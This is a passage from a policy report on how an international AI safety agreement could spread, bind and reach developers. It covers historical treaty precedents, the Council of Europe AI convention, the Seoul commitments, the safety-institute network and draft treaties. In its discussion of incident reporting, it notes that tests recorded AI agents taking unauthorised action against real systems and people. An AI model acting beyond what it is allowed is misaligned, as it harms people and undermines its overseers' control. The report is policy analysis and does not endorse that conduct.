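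Most other studies found a smaller effect. Kida and Paetzold cite earlier work that detected little or no effect, and a study of payment messages that found listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments. Lagarda and Verastegui, using newer methods and several kinds of data, put the fall in inflows at 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $0.3 billion to $0.7 billion a quarter in the same example. They also found that countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list. The effect is therefore probably real, but the IMF figure is best read as a high estimate.

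Neither paper measures whether listing reduces money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui say so, and cite research arguing that listing can trap poorer countries in cycles of superficial compliance. An AI regime that published a similar list could have the same problem if developers learned to produce the right documents without making their models safer.

The threat also works unevenly. Iran, North Korea and Burma were still on the black list in October 2026 (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). Iran and North Korea have few remaining ties to foreign banks that a listing could damage. At its meeting that month, FATF took Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list and put Vietnam on notice for slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*,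 2026). A 2016 review faulted the United States for failing to record who really owns its companies, but FATF never listed it. Few banks could have afforded to avoid American customers anyway.

### What the successes have in common

The agreements spread fastest where countries lost something by staying out. The Montreal Protocol threatened outsiders' trade, and FATF threatened their access to banks. Both now reach nearly every country. The Budapest Convention offers a smaller benefit and has grown more slowly. The Ottawa Convention is an exception. It gained over 120 signatures with almost no benefits reserved for members, but most of its early members gave up little by joining.

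A large economy backed each threat that worked. China was outside all four regimes when they began, while the United States was outside only Ottawa. The cases are therefore better evidence for how an AI agreement would work with the United States but not China than for how one would work with neither. Ottawa, the closest precedent for an agreement with neither, is the weakest of the four at restraining powerful outsiders.

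Three of the regimes affected states that had not joined, by giving them a text to copy, a limit to respect or a list to avoid. This worked best for measures that states wanted anyway or could easily adopt, such as a definition of hacking, and worst for restrictions on weapons in wartime.

### The objection that these cases mislead

All four regimes are well known because they grew, so almost any feature they share could look like a cause of their success, even if it was also common among agreements that failed. A fair test would need to include every agreement that started without a major power, and nobody appears to have compiled a list of them.

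Some of these treaties have failed to attract the major powers. The Moon Agreement of 1979, which would put the Moon's resources under international control, has fewer than twenty parties, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 2021 and has more than 70 parties, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Its supporters deliberately followed the Ottawa method, relying on middle powers, campaigners and a vote that no great power could block. The method worked much better for landmines, which most armies could do without, than for nuclear weapons, which nuclear powers see as the basis of their security.

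*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes failures in agreements that did include major powers. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while it was a party. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls by consensus, Russia has blocked updates to the lists of controlled goods. A major power can therefore paralyse an agreement it belongs to, which weakens the case for waiting until both the United States and China agree.

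The objection means that the four cases can't be used to estimate how often a small group succeeds. They can still show that a mechanism is possible. The Montreal Protocol, for example, shows that a trade ban combined with funding can bring in China. The failures make it more plausible that these incentives mattered, because neither the Moon Agreement nor the nuclear ban treaty offers outsiders much for joining.

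### Where AI differs

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, much as a few now train the most capable AI models. This concentration helped the Montreal Protocol because the main producers' governments were members, but it is a handicap for an AI group without the United States and China. If the group copied Montreal's entry rule and required members to account for two-thirds of the computing power used for frontier training, its treaty could not take effect without the United States. The Ottawa mine-ban treaty could make progress country by country because each state that stopped laying mines spared its own people and neighbours, but an AI group would make no such progress by recruiting states without frontier developers.

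FATF's method also depends on intermediaries that can drop a customer without losing much money. The nearest equivalents in AI are cloud companies, which rent developers the computers they use to train models. But several of the largest develop frontier models or have invested in companies that do, and would lose money by enforcing a list against those developers.

AI also changes faster than most treaties can. The Montreal Protocol is the most useful precedent. If consensus fails, its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every party after six months without ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment that each state must ratify. FATF can revise its recommendations without ratification because they are not law. The Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention got three ratifications in four years, which shows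 how slow ratification can be. Even a six-month delay may be too long for an AI threshold that, by Heim and Koessler's estimate, could need revising every couple of months.

AI development is also harder to observe than the conduct these earlier treaties covered. CFCs mix into the air, so a few stations can measure how much the whole world emits. Scientists used such measurements to discover in 2018 that someone had been releasing CFC-11 in breach of the ban since about 2012. They later traced much of it to eastern China, where emissions then fell. Detection took about six years even though anyone could sample the gas. Mines leave victims, and cybercrime laws are public. The only signs of a training run outside the data centre are its use of chips and electricity, and testers may not recognise a dangerous ability even in a model they can examine.

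Inspectors could fill part of this gap, but Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared that companies' secrets would be exposed. AI developers would raise the same concern, and their secrets are more valuable.

Even inspectors with legal authority have depended on tips. Defectors exposed the Soviet weapons programme, and an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. International inspectors then confirmed violations in Iran. Hidden work on frontier AI would also need many skilled people, any of whom might talk. If an agreement protected employees who reported violations, their reports might therefore reveal more than its official inspections, though only in countries where they could speak safely.

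## AI agreements already open to states

Governments have already made several agreements on AI, and the tests of spread, bind and reach apply to them. The only treaty among them is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which is not yet in force.

### The Framework Convention's slow start

The United States, Britain, the European Union and seven others signed the Framework Convention when it opened in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). They were 15 members of the Council of Europe, five other states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026.

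The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from the Council's member states. The EU is not a state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. In the e-commerce agreement, by contrast, the EU's acceptance counts as 27 acceptances. No EU country has signed the convention separately, probably because the EU regulates AI through EU-wide law. Of the Council's other 19 members, four (Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey) have not signed.

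Even a willing government can take years to ratify. Switzerland, whose official Thomas Schneider chaired the negotiations, decided in February 2025 to ratify, but planned to have a draft law ready for consultation only by the end of 2026. If four more signatories, three of them Council members, ratified this month, the Framework Convention would take effect on 1 April 2027. It could still match the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which had the same threshold and entered into force about 31 months after opening for signature. But the Framework Convention has only one ratification, compared with four for the Budapest Convention at the same point.

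The delay also keeps out new applicants. Under Article 31, the Council cannot invite states that did not help draft the text until the convention enters into force. India, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea therefore cannot join now, even if every signatory wanted them to. Each party will be able to veto an invitation, so the Council's parliamentary assembly, PACE, overstated the treaty's openness when it described it as open to all states worldwide.

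Eleven states outside the Council can sign without an invitation, but six have not: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. Costa Rica and Peru were working to join DEPA during the same period. GPPi expects the convention's value to depend on ratifications beyond Europe, but no state outside Europe has ratified it so far.

Signatories are probably slow to ratify because they gain little by hurrying. The convention offers no market access or funding, and a government that ratifies late loses only influence over the first meetings. The need for new law does not explain the delay, since most signatories could ratify without much of it.

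### What a party would have to do

Like DEPA's consumer clause, most of the convention's articles use firm wording, under which each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures. The breadth of the word "measures" weakens this obligation. According to the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report, it can include existing laws, administrative steps and even non-binding guidance. The drafters also state there that they intended to apply existing human rights obligations to AI, not to create new ones.

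Two of the treaty's duties give parties less discretion. Article 26 requires each party to have an independent body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 24 requires each party to report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done.

The table compares the convention with the five candidate obligations for AI safety.

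| Candidate obligation | Nearest provision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety frameworks | Risk measures must include documentation (Article 16) | A duty to publish |
| Reporting serious incidents | Parties exchange information on risks "as appropriate" (Article 25) | A definition, a deadline and a duty on developers |
| Giving official testers access | Parties require testing before first use "where appropriate" (Article 16) | A right for officials to do the testing |
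| Securing model weights | Measures for reliability "could include" security requirements (Article 12) | An obligation to have such requirements |
| Limiting training | Parties assess whether to ban certain uses (Article 16) | Any limit on training |

The Framework Convention still requires more than DEPA's AI article. Under DEPA, a government that had only published guidelines would probably not be in breach if a domestic developer released a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon. The convention requires governments to have measures to identify and reduce risks to human rights, including the right to life. If the government had agreed to apply the convention fully to companies, guidelines alone would probably not be enough to comply.

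### Companies, security and research

A government does not have to apply the convention fully to every company. Under Article 3, the rules cover public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party must "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, such measures can be voluntary.

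When it signs or ratifies, each party must declare how it will cover companies. Norway will apply the convention to them in full, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The remaining signatories, including the United States and Britain, which host leading developers, have yet to declare. A party can change its declaration at any time. The drafters expected governments to grow stricter as their own regulation developed, but a government could also become less strict.

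PACE called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole" and urged members to choose full application. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds it hard to distinguish the two options clearly, since a party decides for itself what its companies must do under either one. The choice matters most for a government that wants to rely on voluntary promises. As with DEPA, the first party to accept the terms already met them. The EU's declaration changes little because the AI Act already covered companies that sell or use AI systems in Europe.

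Three exclusions apply whichever option a party chooses:

- National security. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, so a company working for an intelligence service can fall outside it. The activities must still respect international law.
- Defence. The convention does not cover it at all.
- Research and development. The convention does not cover systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

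The research exclusion is the most awkward for frontier AI, because several of the main dangers arise before release. Thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and developers use their newest models internally, including for AI research, before selling them. The treaty does not define "made available for use", so it is unclear whether it covers a model that thousands of a company's employees use every day or only models offered to outsiders. The parties' promise to exchange information does extend to risks found in research, so a government could pass on a warning about an unreleased model, although it could also decide that doing so was not appropriate.

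### Follow-up without penalties

A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, will read the national reports, discuss problems and make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the text. The treaty sets no timetable for its meetings. Parties in a dispute must seek a settlement by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. A dispute goes to a tribunal only if both sides agree, and the treaty provides no penalties. DEPA's penalties are mild, but its dispute procedure is much fuller. A party can leave the treaty on little more than three months' notice.

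Domestic institutions may enforce more of the convention than other governments do. Each party must have an independent oversight body, which could investigate a ministry or, where national law allows, a company. The European Court of Human Rights regularly uses other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets human rights law, as Stoyanova points out. Through its judgments, the convention's principles could influence countries that never ratify it. This route is slow and limited to the Council's 46 members, and the court would rule on harm to particular people, not on whether a model was safe to train.

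Tightening the text would be difficult because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. The drafters expected major changes to come through separate protocols, and the preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues. A protocol on frontier AI is legally possible, but ratification could be slow, as it has been for the Budapest Convention's Second Protocol.

### The price of an American signature

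The first published draft, in June 2022, was much stricter than the treaty. It covered both public and private actors and gave people affected by AI specific rights, including the rights to access records about a system's use, to have a human review, and to know when they were dealing with a machine. In the July 2023 draft, the negotiators dropped direct coverage of companies and most of these rights, but kept a "right to know" about dealing with a machine. In the final text, each party "shall seek to ensure" that people are notified, "as appropriate for the context".

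Reporting at the time attributed much of this to the United States, which took part as an observer. In January 2023 the negotiators excluded campaign groups from the drafting sessions. Anonymous sources told the news site Euractiv that the Council's staff were under American pressure to exclude them, according to Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*. *From EU’s AI ambitions at risk* reproduces a June 2023 Euractiv article that described an American-led push to leave private companies out of the treaty.

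The dispute over companies stopped the talks in January 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies, and wanted each government to decide whether to include its own (Akin Gump, *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, 2024). The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover both the public and private sectors by default, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2024). But European governments wanted American support because most leading AI companies are American. The choice in Article 3 was the compromise. The Commission did get a duty on every party to take some action on companies, which a pure opt-in would not have included.

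It is hard to say how much the United States softened the treaty. Stoyanova notes that the governments' positions are confidential, and the press relied partly on unnamed officials. Four other governments made the same threat, and at least Britain, Canada and Japan might have insisted on similar terms without the United States. The Council had also chosen a framework treaty, with broad principles and wide discretion, after a 2020 study described detailed rules as premature and general ones as likely to be accepted by more states.

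The concession secured a signature from the Biden administration on the opening day, two months before the election that returned Donald Trump to the presidency. More than two years later, the United States has not ratified, and its other decisions give little reason to expect it to. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving the Venice Commission, another Council of Europe body, which advises on constitutional law. Before the G20's December 2026 summit in Miami, a White House official said that the United States would press member countries not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*).

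The negotiators therefore weakened the terms for every party in exchange for a signature that does not commit the United States to those terms. Japan, Canada and Britain also signed, and their policies are less hostile to the treaty, but none of them has ratified it either. The American signature still stands, so a later government could ratify the treaty.

### The network of AI safety institutes

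Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in late 2023, and other governments followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU promised to link their work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

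Since then several members have stopped using the word "safety" in their names. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, and it describes the members' joint work fairly well.

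The network's members mainly compare ways of testing models. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, to see whether their results matched. Members later tested models in several languages and, in 2025, AI agents, checking whether the agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud and cyberattacks. They found that small differences in set-up, such as how many attempts an agent gets, can change the results. A treaty that relied on official tests would need common methods, and the network is the only group of governments working on them at this scale.

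The network's first exercises used models whose weights anyone can download, so they did not show whether members would share access to a secret model. It has no treaty and places no legal duties on its members. Most institutes also depend on developers' goodwill. The American and British institutes test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, while the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model. If a developer refused to cooperate with the British institute, the other members could do nothing about it.

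Membership has required little of governments, which helps explain why the United States has remained a member. This is the only one of these arrangements in which American officials regularly work with other governments on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities.

### The Seoul commitments

At the same summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, as well as South Korea's Naver, France's Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Britain and South Korea organised the commitments, but only the companies made them, so no state is bound.

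The companies' promises go further than any government's. Each company promised to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below that level, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not. On paper this limits training. The weakness is that each company sets its own threshold, measures its own models and can rewrite its framework.

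Compliance has been partial. The companies promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By the end of that year METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, listed twelve of the 20 signatories as having published frameworks. In August 2025 some 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety testing. Google disputed this and faced no formal consequence.

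Reputation probably works best on companies that sell to cautious businesses and governments, and less well on those whose customers mainly want a cheap and capable model. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, did not sign the commitments. Still, the commitments gave legislators a practice to write into law. In September 2025 California passed a statute requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. These companies had already promised to publish frameworks, which made it harder for them to argue that the requirement was impractical. The law did not depend on a treaty, and it reaches many of the developers that a treaty among other countries would miss.

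### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Early signatories included Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026, and Argentina, Chile and Costa Rica joined that June. Pax Silica has attracted more new members in its first year than DEPA has in more than six years.

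Pax Silica is a political declaration, not a treaty, in which members agreed to cooperate on investment, trusted suppliers and the protection of sensitive technology from countries of concern. Protecting technology could help keep rivals from obtaining model weights, but the declaration imposes no AI safety duties on members, such as setting security standards for developers, testing their models or collecting incident reports.

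The group matters to AI safety because its members include the United States, which has most of the frontier developers, and several countries that supply the chips and equipment those developers need. If members made access to chips conditional on safety rules, the rules would reach far more of the industry than the Framework Convention does. Nothing suggests that the United States intends this. It built the group to compete with China, and a member that proposed new limits on American developers would be asking it to change the group's purpose.

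The group's quick growth is no evidence that governments would accept safety duties, because joining demands little and promises commercial benefits.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of the largest economies, and Burnham wants members to agree the compact that year. He had announced in September that Britain would use the presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, presenting Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

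*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public must be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

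The second and third guardrails correspond to incident reporting and access for testers, two of the five candidate obligations. None of the four guardrails would limit training, although Burnham justified the plan by warning that AI may soon improve itself with little human involvement. Depending on how negotiators word the first guardrail, a government could meet it by limiting AI self-improvement or just by asking developers to monitor it.

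Britain has not said what legal form the compact would take, but the available evidence suggests a political agreement supported by technical standards. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the Miami summit. The government's first task at the G20 will be to win agreement on them, according to Politico's analysis as summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). The G20 has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and its leaders normally issue joint statements that are not legally binding.

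Such statements can still have effects. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the British prime minister who hosted the G20 in London in April 2009, after the financial crisis. The leaders created the Financial Stability Board, whose standards are not legally binding but which many governments have written into their banking rules. That worked partly because every member already had a regulator with power over its banks. Few of them have a comparable regulator for AI developers, and Britain has no dedicated AI law. It intends to seek international agreement first, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). Other governments may reasonably ask why they should commit to duties that Britain does not yet impose.

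The G20 gives the plan its best chance of wide reach because the United States and China both belong, and a text that both accepted would cover nearly all frontier developers. The biggest obstacle is that the group works by consensus, so either country could block or dilute the compact. American opposition to new oversight bodies may not rule out an agreement, because the institutes that could do the checking already exist. The US administration is also divided over AI policy (Curi 2026, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*), so its position could change during 2027. The timing is poor, however, because the two powers are moving further apart, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found.

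If consensus fails, Britain could continue with willing governments. According to Enikos, the plan is a "coalition of the willing" and Burnham aims to unite rich countries around common standards. If other states could join later, this would be an open plurilateral agreement, but no public document sets out such a fallback.

Independent experts could check whether a developer follows its own safety procedures, but they could not yet assure governments that the procedures are enough. The AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

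### The instruments compared

The table gives each instrument's status in early December 2026, except that the Framework Convention's figures date from late October. The Seoul commitments and the institutes' network have the widest reach among American developers, but they impose no legal duties.

| Instrument | Spread | Bind | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | 21 signatories, one ratification, not in force | Legal duties once in force, with wide discretion and no penalties | United States signed but has not ratified; China outside; weak on companies; excludes defence, national security and much research |
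| Institutes' network | Ten founding members, including the EU | No legal duties | Includes the United States and Britain, not China; most members need developers' consent to test unreleased models |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies, no states | Public promises, with thresholds that each company sets | Most leading American developers and a few Chinese ones, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba |
| Pax Silica | More than ten states | Political declaration with no AI safety duty | United States and important chip suppliers, not China |
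| Manchester Compact | Proposal only | Legal form not announced | Potentially both major powers, through the G20 |

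## Designs for a joinable AI safety agreement

No treaty in force obliges a government to supervise frontier developers. Researchers have drafted several that would. The drafts share many features, including thresholds based on training compute and outside checks on the largest models, and differ mainly over which states must take part from the start.

### Where the frontier developers are

Few states host the companies that such a treaty would regulate. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for frontier developers in twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India and South Korea. They used the threshold in California's 2025 law, 10²⁶ operations in training. On published estimates, no company headquartered in any of the twenty had trained a model that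 large by 30 July 2026. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train general-purpose models, but smaller ones.

A group without the United States and China would be trying to influence companies that it can neither license nor tax. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its head office in London. British law therefore applies to many of the people who build Google's models, although the parent company is American.

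### Treaties that begin with the United States and China

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. MIRI's researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. The draft proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent this.

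The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Members would also have to move any group of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Since better algorithms could make even small training runs dangerous, the treaty would also restrict some research.

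Scher and colleagues argue that a partial halt would fail. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore put both countries on an Executive Council that would govern the treaty and could later admit others.

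Other states could join, and MIRI lists incentives to do so. Members would share computing clusters for approved uses, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs. Outsiders would lose access to advanced chips, and members would ban imports of outsiders' AI services. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that the treaty would recognise a right to carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities building superintelligence if other methods failed. Few governments outside the two powers would find that clause easy to sign.

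Two of the procedural rules would also suit a smaller group. A technical body could change a compute threshold at once if delay were dangerous, and the change would stand for 30 days unless the Council objected. Leaving would take a state 12 months, during which it would help neutralise its large chip clusters. Under DEPA, by contrast, an amendment needs every party's approval and a party can leave in six months.

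*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) starts from a similar membership, the NATO countries and China, and discusses when such limits should be relaxed. States may be more willing to join an agreement if they know what would end its limits.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and present it as an end goal with a staged plan for reaching it. The proposal usefully describes what a full halt would require, but gives middle powers little to do until the United States and China agree.

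### Treaties that other states could start

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, the legal scholars Villalobos and Maas recommend a framework convention. States would first agree on aims and institutions, then add specific duties through protocols. This lets governments join before they have settled the hardest questions. But Villalobos and Maas warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective, so they want a hybrid with a wide scope and, on subjects where states already agree, firm duties from the start.

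It is not clear that any such subjects exist. Schwab and colleagues sorted national AI rules into four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied had rules in at least three areas, but only 22% of the provisions were legally binding. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required model developers to submit to evaluation or report serious incidents. Governments agree on which subjects to regulate, but the drafters of a hybrid convention would still have to persuade them to accept binding duties.

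Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a project if it found the risk unacceptable. Because a pause would depend on that finding, the treaty is easier to sign for a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated and so expects no pause. The treaty would also give the institutes a power that most of them lack. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have a safety institute or similar body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what an evaluation finds. A government would have to give its institute legal powers before joining.

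*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) calls for the EU to start a global body whose only purpose is to prevent AI catastrophe. The founding text would leave out human rights so that governments with different values could sign, and optional protocols would add other subjects later. The Council of Europe took the opposite approach. Leaving out human rights removes one reason for China to refuse, but it doesn't address the American objection to new oversight bodies.

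Some researchers have designed a treaty for middle powers to use against both superpowers. It would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software and block AI services from outside. If a country pursued dangerous research, members would jointly impose sanctions, then embargoes, then complete economic isolation. As the group grew, staying out would become harder, until one superpower joined, leaving the other isolated.

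The population threshold would be much harder to reach than the GDP one. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce well over a fifth of the world's output but have only about 760 million people, roughly 9% of the world's population. The treaty would need India or several other large developing countries, and India has avoided binding digital rules far milder than these. The plan also assumes members would share the cost of retaliation. The United States could instead pressure them one at a time and offer each a good reason to leave.

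*Some Simple Economics of AGI* recommends a less confrontational plan, in which a coalition of democracies admits AI services to its markets only if they meet verifiable safety standards. Its success would depend on how much developers want access to those markets.

### A reporting duty for DEPA, from text to penalty

DEPA's AI article obliges its parties only to endeavour to promote governance frameworks. Suppose that they signed a second protocol replacing that paragraph with a firm duty:

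> Each Party shall adopt or maintain a law that requires any company offering a covered AI model in its territory to report a serious incident to a named authority within 15 days of learning of it, and that penalises a failure to report.

The wording has the four elements that Schwab and colleagues consider necessary for an enforceable duty: someone to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline and a consequence. Only three of the 27 reporting provisions they found had both a deadline and a consequence. Two were in EU law and one was in a Brazilian rule for the courts.

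The parties would have to agree on which models the protocol covers. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. South Korea's is 10²⁶, with two further tests, so the EU regulates a model between the two figures but Korea does not. Singapore's framework instead uses the kind of content a model produces. The protocol could set one figure and let the Joint Committee revise it. The committee has to meet only once a year, but the treaty text from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry lets it work by email.

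The definition of a serious incident matters even more. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and two developers described AI agents that had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs. A definition limited to harm to customers would exclude these events. None of the twenty jurisdictions imposes a binding duty to report near misses, so covering near misses would make the module stricter than any of their laws.

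An amendment would require all five parties to agree in writing and complete their domestic procedures, and it would take effect 60 days after the last one finished. The first protocol took about eight months from signature to enter into force, but it had only three parties and repeated promises they had already made elsewhere. Costa Rica alone needed 20 months to complete its accession after the members invited it. If Peru or China joined before the vote, it would have a veto too.

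*Domestic law.* At least three of the five parties would need new rules, because Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty on developers to report incidents in Chile, Singapore or South Korea. Chile has only a bill in committee. Singapore recommends reporting incidents above a level of seriousness that it has not defined. South Korea's binding AI law has no reporting channel, although in mid-2026 the government was consulting on a notice that might fill part of the gap. The study did not cover New Zealand or Costa Rica. DEPA has so far mostly required what its members already did, so this would be the first real test of whether they will change their laws to comply.

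The law would also have to be enforceable against foreign companies. The clause covers any company that offers a model in a party's territory, so it applies to an American developer selling subscriptions in Santiago. To make a fine collectable, the law could require the developer to appoint a local representative, as the EU's AI Act does.

Other parties could easily check whether a law existed, because DEPA requires them to publish their laws. They could also ask questions about it, and a party that receives a formal request for information before mediation has 20 days to answer. Checking whether developers obeyed the law would be harder, and the best way would be to compare the reports that different parties received. If a developer told Korea about an incident that had also affected users in Chile, and Chile had heard nothing, either the developer had broken Chilean law or Chile was not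 applying it. For this to work, the parties would have to share a minimum set of facts despite DEPA's exceptions for security and commercial secrets. DEPA already requires a party to keep information confidential if the sender marks it confidential, which might reassure developers.

*Breach.* Suppose Chile passed the law without a penalty, several developers ignored it, and New Zealand complained. A tribunal could decide the case mostly by reading the statute. If Chile had a proper law but never enforced it, New Zealand would have to prove a pattern of neglect. Showing that the incidents were serious might require technical experts, but a DEPA tribunal can consult experts only if both sides agree, so Chile could refuse. The protocol would have to remove that veto. It could also borrow DEPA's timetable for perishable goods, which would bring the final report about two months earlier, to roughly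 seven months after the complaint.

New Zealand could eventually suspend a party's benefits under the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) for breaking the rules, but these benefits are worth little. The protocol could also let members stop sharing incident reports with that party, though this would leave everyone less informed. The fines that each party's domestic law imposes on developers therefore matter most. If these fines were large enough to notice, companies would have a reason to report incidents even if no government ever brought a case against another.

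The module would make accession harder because DEPA does not let newcomers choose among its provisions, so all eight applicants would have to accept it. To avoid this, the willing members could sign a separate protocol that bound only those who ratified it. General treaty law allows this if the original treaty does not forbid it and the other parties' rights are unaffected. Governments elsewhere could also copy the clause. The Digital Cooperation Organization's *Model Digital Economy Agreement with Commentary* (2026), for example, offers text that countries can adapt for their own digital agreements.

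### The five obligations if the host states stay out

**Publishing safety frameworks.** A group without the United States and China could require every developer that sells to its citizens to publish a safety framework. Many American developers already do so because of California's law and the promises they made in Seoul, so the gain would come mainly from companies that made no such promise, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework. But non-members could read the frameworks as easily as members, so the requirement would give no state a reason to join. Publication also would not prove that a company follows its framework.

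**Reporting serious incidents.** Members would gain information that nobody now collects. Each reporting rule that Schwab and colleagues found requires one company or public body to report on what it controls, and no authority has the task of combining the reports. If the same fault appeared in three companies' models, no regulator would be responsible for noticing. A small group of countries could set up an office to combine reports and share the results only among members. The office would mainly receive reports of incidents that affected users in those countries. If an agent misbehaved in a Californian laboratory, the developer could argue that Chile was not entitled to a report, and Chile might learn of the incident only from an employee.

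**Giving official testers access.** Members could require developers to give official testers access to their models as a condition of sale. Testers would know at once if a company had refused access or given them too little time. Independent evaluators now work under voluntary arrangements, and Schwab and colleagues cite reports that access is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks. Small states would benefit most. Costa Rica, for example, is unlikely to staff its own laboratory but could use results from Korea's or Singapore's. This obligation therefore has the clearest club benefit. The condition would not cover models that a developer uses only internally, which are usually its newest.

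**Securing model weights.** The group could protect only the copies of the weights on its own territory. This would still be worth doing if American developers run their models in members' data centres, because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy. Members could inspect these data centres and test their defences, though a successful theft might leave no sign. They would also gain investment, since developers have a commercial reason to prefer secure sites.

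A limit on training would fail without the states that host most large training runs. Members would have few such runs to limit, and any they stopped could move elsewhere. At best, a small group could agree the limit in advance and bring it into force only when states with most of the world's frontier computing power had joined. Members would give up almost nothing in the meantime. A future American or Chinese government could then join a finished agreement, though the agreement itself would not give it a reason to do so.

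### What members could withhold

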